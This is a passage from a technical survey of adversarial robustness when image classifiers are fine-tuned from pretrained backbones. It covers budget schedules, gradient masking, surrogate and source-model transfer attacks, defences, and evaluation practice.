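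On all seven datasets, updating only the last layer gave even less robustness than updating all the weights. But updating fewer weights isn't always worse. Li and colleagues found that bias tuning gave a better-than-average trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR tasks.

The results so far concern clean target training. Adversarial training can repair at least some of the inherited weaknesses and make use of what else the ordinary weights contain. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of starting points, starting from ordinary pretrained weights instead of random ones raised robust accuracy by 8 points on Caltech256 and by 16 on CUB200. Ordinary weights are therefore useful, but training from them adversarially is difficult.

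### Learning that starts late

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Jonas Ngnawé and colleagues ran adversarial fine-tuning from six ordinary backbones. ViT-B and ResNet-50 were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, were first trained on a larger version with about 22,000 classes. The other two were CLIP models, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, trained on about two billion captioned web images.

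The target datasets were Caltech256, CUB200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 models of car) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 variants of aircraft). Each run updated every weight for 50 epochs, training on adversarial examples generated with seven steps of Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting attack from AutoAttack. The tests used ten steps.

With the usual fixed perturbation budget, adversarially fine-tuned networks often struggled to learn the task at all. Ngnawé and colleagues compared adversarially fine-tuned ViT and Swin models with the same backbones fine-tuned on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by as much as 14% at a budget of just 1/255, and by at least 10% in every case at 4/255. On Aircraft at 4/255, Swin reached only 7.7% clean accuracy, compared with 1% for random guessing. They call this drop in accuracy from clean fine-tuning "suboptimal transfer".

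Clean fine-tuning raises validation accuracy from the first epoch, but adversarial fine-tuning delays the rise. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy stayed below 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars, and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and the length of the delay had a correlation of more than 90% with the final drop in clean accuracy.

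Part of this correlation comes from how delay is measured. Some runs never passed 5% accuracy, so they count as having both the longest delay and nearly the worst result. A late start is still a plausible cause of poor results. The learning rate follows a falling cosine curve, so if it ends at zero, a network that starts learning at epoch 30 does so at about a third of the peak rate.

A toy example suggests why learning stalls. Suppose the backbone supplies one feature z, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the head multiplies it by a weight w. With labels y = ±1, the loss is

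ln(1 + e^(−w·y·z))

On clean images y·z = 1, and the loss falls as w grows. If an attacker can move the feature by up to 3, then for positive w they can bring y·z down to −2. The loss becomes ln(1 + e^(2w)), which rises with w. A negative w is even worse. The best choice is therefore w = 0, which makes the classifier ignore the image.

The backbone could reduce the damage by making z more stable, but its gradient passes through the head and is zero when the head's weights are zero. Neither part can improve until the other does. At a budget that moves the feature by only 0.3, the worst value of y·z is 0.7, so the loss falls as w grows from zero and learning can begin.

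Real heads start from random weights and real backbones have many features, some of them fairly stable, so a network usually escapes this kind of stall eventually. But the losses Ngnawé and colleagues measured for Swin on Cars look like one. For about the first 20 epochs, the clean and adversarial losses were almost equal, so the attack made little difference, as it would if the network gave nearly the same output for every image.

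Their explanation is that strong attacks distort useful features early on, and that the clean and adversarial objectives pull the weights in different directions near an ordinary starting point. Xu and colleagues had measured such a conflict between gradients during robust fine-tuning. When Ngnawé and colleagues ran clean fine-tuning on Cars, the clean loss fell while the adversarial loss rose. *LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, also reports that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders is often unstable early on and ends with worse clean accuracy.

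### Raising the budget during training

The remedy is to let the network learn the task first and to strengthen the attack gradually. At epoch t, the budget is

ε(t) = ε_g · min( 1, max( 0, (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) ) )

where ε_g is the target budget. Training is clean until epoch T₁, the budget then rises in a straight line until T₂, and it stays at ε_g for the remaining epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget is 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and reaches the full 4/255 at epoch 37.

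They took both numbers from Swin on Aircraft, the worst case in their first experiments, and used them everywhere. In that worst case, clean fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11, and learning with a fixed budget was delayed until about epoch 37 on average. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six backbones.

| Target | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, schedule | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, schedule |
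|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37 / 3.47 | 69.23 / 29.82 | 2.58 / 1.77 | 64.83 / 20.52 |
| Caltech256 | 65.42 / 43.00 | 81.02 / 48.93 | 50.37 / 25.67 | 75.48 / 33.55 |
| Cars | 25.73 / 14.22 | 82.43 / 45.33 | 4.65 / 2.50 | 77.25 / 28.45 |
| CUB200 | 47.24 / 23.56 | 77.39 / 34.60 | 19.45 / 5.26 | 70.16 / 17.44 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.00 / 18.82 | 70.82 / 21.50 | 19.95 / 5.66 | 59.02 / 8.59 |

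The schedule raised clean accuracy for every backbone, dataset and budget, but its effect on robust accuracy was mixed. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 cases, all on Caltech256, CUB200 or Stanford Dogs, where it had not failed outright. At 8/255, the schedule did better in 27 of 30 cases according to the published figures, although the paper's text says 28. The schedule therefore mainly helps runs that would otherwise have learned little. Where adversarial fine-tuning already works, the schedule tends to raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness somewhat.

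Swin on Aircraft at 4/255 is typical of the cases where fine-tuning failed with the fixed budget and the schedule helped. Robust accuracy was 4.8% with the fixed budget and 32.0% with the schedule, while a robust Swin fine-tuned with the fixed budget reached 56.5%. The schedule closed a little over half of the gap in robust accuracy and nearly all of the gap in clean accuracy, reaching 73.8% against the robust Swin's 74.0%.

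On Aircraft and Cars, AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin's robust accuracy by no more than 1.2 points at either budget, so this robustness doesn't depend on a weak test.

The order of the attacks matters as well as their average strength. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing the budget at random between zero and ε_g at each epoch. This gives an average budget of 0.5 ε_g, close to the schedule's average of 0.51 ε_g over the 50 epochs. But Swin trained with random budgets reached only 7.9% robust accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255, because strong attacks could come before the network had learned the task.

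They varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin on Cars. These are some of the results at 4/255.

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

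Switching suddenly from clean training to the full budget at epoch 12 made the network collapse, and it never recovered. By then it relied on features that a full-strength attack could overturn, so the quickest way to reduce the loss was presumably to stop telling the classes apart. Raising the budget gradually avoids this, but time spent below the target has a drawback, because the network needs full-strength training to become robust to full-strength attacks.

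Reaching the full budget at epoch 25 or 30 gave 4 to 5 points more robust accuracy than the standard setting and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points. A shorter ramp is therefore worth trying for developers who care mostly about robustness. An automatic version sets the timing from validation accuracy, with a patience of five epochs and a tolerance of 2%. It also avoids the failures, but its results are somewhat worse overall than those of the fixed timetable.

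The schedule should also save a little computation, because the clean epochs need no attack. With seven attack steps, skipping the attack for 12 of 50 epochs reduces the number of passes over the data from 400 to 316, or by 21%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 with a fixed budget and got much better results at 8/255 than Ngnawé and colleagues did.

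| ResNet-50, ordinary start, 8/255 | CUB200, clean / robust (%) | Stanford Dogs, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed budget | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, fixed budget | 30.89 / 8.27 | 27.14 / 6.95 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, schedule | 59.49 / 8.68 | 50.89 / 6.92 |

The older fixed-budget networks had about twice the robust accuracy of the scheduled ones, but their clean accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower. The two teams used different optimisers, ImageNet weights and test attacks, and slightly different training sets, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. The search for training settings is one possible cause. Ngnawé and colleagues chose theirs by clean accuracy, in a 30-minute search that drops unpromising settings early, and such a search may work badly when even good settings show no progress for many epochs.

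They tuned the settings for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, so the tuning doesn't favour the schedule. Their fixed-budget Swin is also not a weak baseline, since it reached 38.10% on Caltech256 at 8/255, compared with 34.77% in Hua and colleagues' experiments. But for ResNet-50 at least, better settings may improve robustness more than the schedule does.

The schedule makes little difference when the target task is easy. On Imagenette, an ImageNet subset of ten easily distinguished classes, Swin reached 85.07% robust accuracy at 4/255 with a fixed budget and 85.48% with the schedule.

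### Expected robustness

A choice between two models is awkward when one has better clean accuracy and the other better robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a single score, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every budget from zero to the target:

(1 / ε_g) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_g

This measure is the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, divided by the range of budgets. They estimate it with the trapezoid rule, measuring accuracy at steps of 1/255 and averaging each pair of neighbouring values. Two invented models illustrate the calculation for a target of 4/255.

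| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 80 | 70 | 58 | 45 | 32 |
| Model B, accuracy (%) | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

For A, the averages of neighbouring values are 75, 64, 51.5 and 38.5, and their mean is 57.25%. For B, they are 57.5, 52.5, 47.5 and 42.5, and their mean is 50%. A scores higher even though B is 8 points more accurate at the full budget.

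That happens because the trapezoid rule gives little weight to the worst case. Accuracy at the target budget counts for one eighth of the score at 4/255 and one sixteenth at 8/255. In the published results for Stanford Dogs at 4/255, for example, the schedule lowered the ordinary ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 31.61% to 26.31% but raised its expected robustness from 50.61% to 53.19%.

Whether it makes sense to rank models this way depends on the attacker. The score is the expected accuracy when the attack budget is drawn uniformly at random for each image and the attacker makes the best use of it. This may suit a system that mostly receives clean or lightly altered images. But an attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to use less, so only the last column matters against that attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues accept that the budget distribution should match the application.

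The schedule improved expected robustness in all 60 comparisons that started from ordinary backbones. A large gain in clean accuracy can raise expected robustness by itself, so this result doesn't show that robust accuracy improved in every case. For ResNet-50 at 4/255, expected robustness rose on all five datasets, but robust accuracy rose substantially on Aircraft and Cars, barely changed on CUB200, and fell on the other two.

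### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison, robust pretraining was valuable, but an ordinary start also produced considerable robustness. This counts against their literal claim that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness", and the schedule strengthens the case against it.

A developer who can choose between weights needs to know whether robust ones are still preferable. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 4/255. Robust backbones use the fixed budget, which generally suits them better.

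| Backbone | Start | Training budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary, ImageNet | Schedule | 11.10 | 34.74 | 19.30 |
| ResNet-50 | Robust, ImageNet | Fixed | 41.80 | 48.83 | 45.80 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary, ImageNet | Schedule | 32.00 | 56.39 | 43.20 |
| Swin-B | Robust, ImageNet | Fixed | 56.50 | 61.12 | 60.10 |
| ViT-B | Ordinary, ImageNet | Schedule | 13.20 | 41.69 | 19.10 |
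| ViT-B | Ordinary, CLIP | Schedule | 33.90 | 46.64 | 58.60 |
| ViT-B | Robust, ImageNet | Fixed | 43.30 | 57.73 | 49.30 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary, ImageNet | Schedule | 38.00 | 61.45 | 57.70 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary, CLIP | Schedule | 50.70 | 52.68 | 74.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Robust, ImageNet | Fixed | 62.00 | 67.11 | 68.40 |

For ResNet-50, Swin and the ImageNet versions of ViT, the ordinary and robust backbones share an architecture and pretraining datasets. Starting from the robust backbone gave better results in all nine comparisons, by an average of 21.5 points, and again in all nine at 8/255, by an average of 15.8 points. Robust weights therefore gave a large advantage even though the training schedule worked against them.

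The CLIP results complicate this. On Cars, the scheduled CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.1%, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt, and was also more accurate on clean images (90.9% against 86.1%). The CLIP ViT beat the robust ViT on Cars by a wider margin. Both CLIP models also led at 8/255. On Aircraft and Caltech256, the robust ConvNeXt led by 11 and 14 points, respectively.

CLIP was pretrained on over a thousand times as many images as the robust ConvNeXt, so this isn't a clean comparison between ordinary and robust pretraining. CLIP's captioned web images probably include many cars labelled with their make and model. The ordinary ConvNeXt with ImageNet weights scored 57.7% on Cars, which suggests that CLIP's result is due to its pretraining and not to the schedule alone. A CLIP model adversarially trained on similar data, such as ΔCLIP, would make the comparison fairer, but Ngnawé and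 colleagues' robust backbones were all pretrained on ImageNet.

The CLIP results overturn an earlier reason for dismissing large clean datasets. CLIP weights did badly in Hua and colleagues' experiments, but those used a fixed budget throughout. Ngnawé and colleagues' CLIP ConvNeXt also did badly with a fixed budget, with 1.6% robust accuracy on Cars at 4/255. Averaged over all five datasets, the two CLIP models were the least robust of the six with the fixed budget, but the CLIP ConvNeXt was the most robust with the schedule. The CLIP weights already contained useful features, but strong early attacks stopped the network from using them.

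Robust pretraining is closer to indispensable when target training can't change the backbone. Linear probing from an ordinary pretrained model fails almost completely, and the schedule is unlikely to help, because the frozen features are just as fragile when the budget reaches its target. In the toy example, w would grow during the clean epochs and then have to return to zero. Nobody has yet reported whether the schedule helps LoRA or adapters, which can change the features a little.

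*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that ordinary pretraining isn't enough, but the proof assumes no adversarial training on the target, so it doesn't apply to Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments.

### The schedule on robust backbones

Ngnawé and colleagues also applied the schedule to robust versions of ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, on Aircraft, Caltech256 and Cars at both budgets. Clean accuracy rose in all 24 cases and robust accuracy fell in 22. On average, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 4.5 at 4/255, while at 8/255 clean accuracy rose by 9.0 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.7.

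The losses were largest on Aircraft, where the robust ConvNeXt fell from 62.0% to 49.7% at 4/255. Twelve epochs of clean training on every weight probably erase much of the backbone's robustness, as full clean fine-tuning usually does, and the later adversarial epochs then have to rebuild it. Expected robustness improved in 15 of the 24 cases, but fell in seven of the eight Aircraft cases.

Only Swin on Cars at 8/255 gained much robust accuracy, rising from 31.9% to 39.1%. With the fixed budget, this network had reached only 67.0% clean accuracy, compared with 83.1% at 4/255, so it seems to have had some of the same trouble learning the task as an ordinary backbone. It had been pretrained with attacks of 4/255, half the new budget. A ramp from 4/255 to 8/255 might make the move to stronger attacks easier without the clean epochs, but Ngnawé and colleagues tested robust backbones only with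 the schedule that starts from zero.

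## White-box and black-box attacks on transferred models

A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded backbone usually keeps the finished weights private, so an outside attacker can't run PGD on them. Black-box tests imitate this situation and usually show much higher accuracy than white-box tests. In the CIFAR comparison, the fully retrained pgd→pgd network had 41.3% accuracy under white-box PGD and 80.9% on PGD images made with another network. But an attacker can often download the same backbone, and attacks made with it can be far more effective.

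### Gradient masking

An attacker with white-box access can also send queries or train a surrogate, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. A model's accuracy under white-box attack should therefore be no higher than its accuracy under black-box attack. If it is higher, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples, often because of gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead to them.

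Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But a lead of 2 becomes a lead of 2,000, and the probability of the wrong class, about e^−2000, is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero too, so accuracy under white-box PGD jumps, while adversarial images made on a surrogate model fool the network as often as before.

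These are vanishing gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also described shattered and stochastic gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the network contains a non-differentiable step. Stochastic gradients depend on randomness in the model at test time.

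Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of gradient masking besides a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget may fail on some images, or random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares FGSM accuracy with AutoAttack accuracy across many models. The two rise together for ordinary models, and the outliers are models that mask their gradients.

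The CIFAR comparison shows one of these symptoms. With all layers retrained, the fgsm→fgsm network scored 72.3% under white-box FGSM but only 66.3% on PGD images made with an unrelated network. Label leaking or catastrophic overfitting could explain this.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) report a more extreme case. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on clean images and attacked them with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MobileNet's lowest accuracy at any budget was 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. The network would then have to give them all the same answer, so its true robust accuracy can't be much above 10%. The PGD attack clearly failed, because of either masked gradients or bad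 settings, such as steps too small to use up the budget.

### Attacks made with the source model

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) studied what an attacker gains from having the source model. They initialised target networks with random weights, the source model's weights, or the weights of a third network that they had also used to initialise the source model. Most of their tasks involved recognising digits in different styles, and they did not use adversarial training.

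Fine-tuned networks were more robust to white-box FGSM than networks trained from random weights. In transfer from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to 600 MNIST images, accuracy under attack was 84.96% with fine-tuning and 50.86% with random weights. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about 16/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested only FGSM, so their result doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning makes a network robust. In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, clean pretraining lowered accuracy under PGD on all seven target datasets. Zhang and colleagues also measured smaller gradients in the fine-tuned network and suggest that a smoother loss made it more robust. But a very confident network also has small gradients, and only a stronger attack could distinguish the two explanations.

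Their black-box attack runs FGSM on the source model, using a target image and its correct label, and submits the result to the target model. It needs no queries. For transfer from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, accuracy at the same budget was as follows:

- above 80% for a target trained from random weights;
- 70.59% when source and target had started from the same third network;
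- 17.53% when the target had started from the source model itself.

To compare models that differ in white-box robustness, Zhang and colleagues define a measure of how well the attack carries over:

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

Here a_b is accuracy under the source-made attack and a_w is accuracy under white-box FGSM. A lower γ means the source-made attack is closer in strength to the white-box attack, and a negative γ means it reduces accuracy more. Fine-tuned targets usually had a lower γ than independently trained ones, and γ was negative in the MNIST-to-USPS case.

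Zhang and colleagues treat the negative value as a sign of how dangerous the source model is. The value is also the warning sign described above. An attacker with white-box access could have used the source model too, so the white-box FGSM score overstated the target's robustness.

One weakness of the metric is that γ can fall simply because a_w rises. If a_b stays at 80% while a_w goes from 50% to 80%, γ falls from 0.6 to 0, although the source-made attack works no better than before. The MNIST-to-USPS result doesn't depend on this, since a_b itself collapsed, but it is an extreme case because the target had only 74 training images, so fine-tuning may have changed the source weights very little.

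Similarity between the tasks helped both the developer and the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues used USPS instead of SVHN as the source for MNIST, the target became more accurate and more robust to white-box FGSM, but also more vulnerable to attacks made with its source. In one exception to the general pattern, starting both networks from MNIST didn't make attacks carry over better between SVHN and a set of synthetic digits, perhaps because MNIST looks very different from both.

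This attack works only if the source and target have the same classes. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, avoid the problem by attacking the features instead of a prediction. With g as the public backbone, they use PGD to maximise

1 − cos( g(x), g(x + δ) )

which pushes an image's features away from their original direction without any labels or head. They tested 352 classifiers built on 21 public backbones, none of them adversarially trained. The attack came close to white-box success. Surrogates with heads of their own worked much less well when the target had updated all its weights, but attacking the backbone directly remained effective. In a test with one backbone, holding its weights was at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights.

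Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, attack vision transformers with a similar loss and choose the layers whose features they can disturb most. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, fully fine-tuned models misclassified 93% of attacked images on average, and models tuned with LoRA misclassified 95%.

They also attacked targets that started from a robust source, a transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 8/255, and were then fine-tuned on clean images. The error rate was well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA, although the two kinds of target had similar clean accuracy. The robust source was a much worse surrogate, presumably because its features are hard to disturb.

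The low error rate after full fine-tuning doesn't mean those models were robust. Training every weight on clean data usually erases inherited robustness, and an attacker who has only the source model can't see weaknesses that the target learned later. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which tends to preserve more of their robustness but also keeps the target closer to the attacker's model.

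### Robust networks as surrogates

Robust networks can be unusually good surrogates for attacking other models. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted attacks using ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks with different levels of robustness, then tested the images on other networks. An attack succeeded only if the other network chose the attacker's target class. The source budgets in the table limit the overall size of the change (‖δ‖₂), while the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

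| Network under attack | Ordinary source (%) | Source trained at ε = 0.1 (%) | Source trained at ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Attacks on convolutional networks such as Xception and VGG16 succeeded most often when the source network was only slightly robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks built on it do not alter those features. A slightly robust source still uses some of them, and its features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. For attacks on adversarially trained networks, the success rate kept rising as the source became more robust.

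Two later studies both found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared four architectures as surrogates and eight as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Robust targets (%) | Ordinary targets (%) |
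|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

These attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. White-box PGD had already reduced every robust model's accuracy to below 13% at 5/255, so the table compares surrogates and doesn't measure how well adversarial training works within its own budget. Awad and colleagues think robust networks share weaknesses because they all attend to the main parts of an object, but their evidence is mostly a few example images.

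In *RobustBlack* (2024), robust surrogates raised attack success on robust targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points, but on an ordinary ResNet-50 they did 35.19 points worse than ordinary surrogates. Awad and colleagues, however, found robust surrogates better on ordinary targets too. The degree of robustness may explain the disagreement, since training at 2/255 gives a fairly weak defence, close to the slight robustness that worked best for Springer and colleagues.

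Davchev and colleagues' black-box attack was a weak test of PGD-trained targets, because its DenseNet surrogate was neither robust nor related to them. Attacks made with the CIFAR-100 source network might have given much lower scores.

A public robust backbone may be both a better starting point for the developer and a better surrogate for the attacker. An attacker can exploit the general features that suit it to many tasks, because many other models rely on them too. Springer and colleagues took their robust networks from earlier work that had found them to be better starting points for transfer learning. Their attacks on convolutional networks worked best with a source budget of 0.1, which is close to the budgets that gave Salman and colleagues the best clean accuracy on most target datasets. If the target started from the attacker's surrogate, the two models share weights as well as general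 features.

It is unknown how much attacks made on the source model matter once the target has been adversarially fine-tuned. Zheng and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ordinary backbones on CIFAR-10 using their own attack at 4/255, and the resulting models had 88% to 95% accuracy under the same attack at 10/255. There seems to be no published test of attacks made on the source model against targets that were both robustly initialised and adversarially fine-tuned.

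Such attacks shouldn't do more damage than a good white-box attack. For the fully retrained pgd→pgd network, accuracy under them would probably fall between the white-box 41.3% and the black-box 80.9%. A developer who relies on keeping the finished weights secret would need to know where in that range it falls.

### Perturbations made without knowing the target task

Downstream-agnostic attacks are designed for an attacker who has a public backbone but knows nothing about the models that developers have built from it. They try to fool every such model by disturbing the backbone's features, often with one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image. In the newer threat model of *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

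Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, propose a defence called ZePAD, which combines three networks. Two are public backbones pretrained by different self-supervised methods and then tuned on attacked images. The developer trains the third on clean local images. Each has its own head, and ZePAD averages their class probabilities with weights proportional to

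c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the network's highest class probability. If the three highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first network gets about 75% of the total weight. The idea is that the clean network will be more confident on clean images and the tuned networks on attacked ones.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, under a downstream-agnostic attack at 10/255. The baseline appears to be the public backbone with only a new head.

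| Target | Clean, baseline | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, baseline | Attacked, ZePAD, one backbone known | Attacked, ZePAD, both backbones known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.57 | 22.41 | 78.27 | 80.05 |
| STL-10 | 82.63 | 82.51 | 52.03 | 73.13 | 75.64 |
| Animals-10 | 88.52 | 98.14 | 54.22 | 88.46 | 86.80 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18 | 94.51 | 17.22 | 74.93 | 80.73 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09 | 73.41 | 33.15 | 62.48 | 52.35 |
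| SVHN | 66.41 | 94.59 | 13.11 | 86.97 | 89.10 |

ZePAD clearly helps against this attack, with little loss of clean accuracy. But the large gains in clean accuracy probably come from training a whole network on the target images, which the baseline doesn't do.

Much of the protection seems to come from adding networks that the attacker doesn't have. In a test on Animals-10 with one backbone, ZePAD raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 74.71%. Without any tuning on attacked images, the three networks reached 59.40%, a rise equal to about 60% of the full gain. The tuning also differs from standard adversarial training, because ZePAD makes the attacked images once, with a separate generator, and doesn't update them as the weights change.

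In the last column, which Lei and colleagues call a white-box test, the attacker has only the two public backbones, not the finished system. On four of the six targets, ZePAD was more accurate when the attacker knew both backbones than when it knew one. The two columns average over different sets of backbones, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, extra knowledge should help an attacker, and this attacker apparently made little use of it. A PGD attack on all three networks and their weighted average would be a much harder test.

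### The minimum for a sound evaluation

A developer who claims that a transferred model is robust should report at least three robust accuracies, all at the same stated budget, alongside clean accuracy:

- **AutoAttack on the finished model.** This estimates the worst case, in which the weights leak or the developer publishes them.
- **A query-based attack run separately on all the test images, with the number of queries.** AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, but its combined score doesn't reveal whether the queries succeeded where the gradients failed. The number matters because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed Square Attack only 10 queries per image, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack. Their finding that the backbone attack beats it is therefore weak evidence.
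- **A surrogate that shares the source weights.** The simplest version attacks the public backbone's features directly. A stronger one also attacks a second copy of the backbone, fine-tuned on similar data by the same method as the target.

It is better to try several surrogates and count an image as safe only if none of them produces a change that fools the model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 surrogate-target pairs per attack. Attacks transferred better when the models shared a backbone, and a low success rate with one surrogate, or on average, could hide weaknesses that another surrogate exposed.

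Accuracy under the second and third tests should be no lower than under AutoAttack. If either is lower, the AutoAttack figure is too high, and the developer should look for masked gradients before reporting that figure as the model's robustness.

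## When a robust start beats the alternatives

Developers who need a robust classifier can usually choose from a few robust backbones and dozens of ordinary ones, some trained on far more images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison of the two. Robust backbones performed best when training on the target task updated only the head or lasted five epochs. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked ninth.

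### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters. Five are robust: a ResNet-50, a ViT-B, a smaller transformer called DeiT-S, and the tiny and base sizes of ConvNeXt. The researchers fine-tuned every backbone with two losses, the standard adversarial loss and TRADES with β = 1. They did so in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5, and linear probing for 50. The training attack was ten-step Auto-PGD at 4/255.

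The six target datasets are small, from 1,020 training images for Flowers102 to 6,922 for Stanford Cars. The others are Caltech101, Aircraft, Oxford Pets and a set of satellite photographs. The researchers trained 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 networks.

Five epochs is a much tighter limit here than it was for Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR. The benchmark updates the weights once every 1,042 images, so five epochs give about 5 updates on Flowers102 and 35 on Stanford Cars, whereas they would give about 240 on CIFAR-10. Few developers would face such a limit in practice, because 50 epochs on Flowers102 involve only 51,000 images, about as many as one epoch on CIFAR-10.

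Each network has five accuracies per dataset. One is for clean images and one is for images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. The other three are for AutoAttack under different limits. The first is the usual 4/255 for each pixel value. The second caps the overall size of the change (‖δ‖₂ ≤ 2) and the third caps the sum of all the changes (‖δ‖₁ ≤ 75), neither of which featured in the fine-tuning. Five accuracies on six datasets make 30 figures, which the benchmark combines in two ways:

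- The sum score adds them up, so a perfect network would score 30.
- The Borda score, named after a voting method, ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and loss on each figure separately. A combination gets roughly one point for every other that it beats, up to a maximum of 2,370.

Neither score measures adversarial robustness alone, since 12 of the 30 figures were measured without an attack. Those 12 mostly reflect clean accuracy, which accuracy on corrupted images follows closely. Li and colleagues also found that robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images tracks clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness trades off against it. An ordinary linear probe that failed under every attack could still have a sum score of up to 12, which is higher than the 9.13 reached by the best linear probe of any kind.

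The Borda score can also rank a model highly when it does no better than guessing. In linear probing, an EfficientNet-B0 trained with TRADES ranks 10th of 80 by Borda score but 77th by sum score. Its sum score is 0.54, and guessing would give 0.55. Presumably it gives every image nearly the same answer, which no attack can change, so it beats all the ordinary backbones whose accuracy under attack falls below the level of guessing.

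The attacks may also have been milder than in a standard AutoAttack test. The researchers describe cycling through the attacks from one test image to the next, which suggests that each image faced only one of the four.

### The overall rankings

The table gives the highest-ranked robust and ordinary backbones by Borda score, with their sum scores out of 30.

| Target training | Best robust backbone | Rank | Sum score | Best ordinary backbone | Rank | Sum score |
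|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | 9 | 16.63 | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k, TRADES | 1 | 19.79 |
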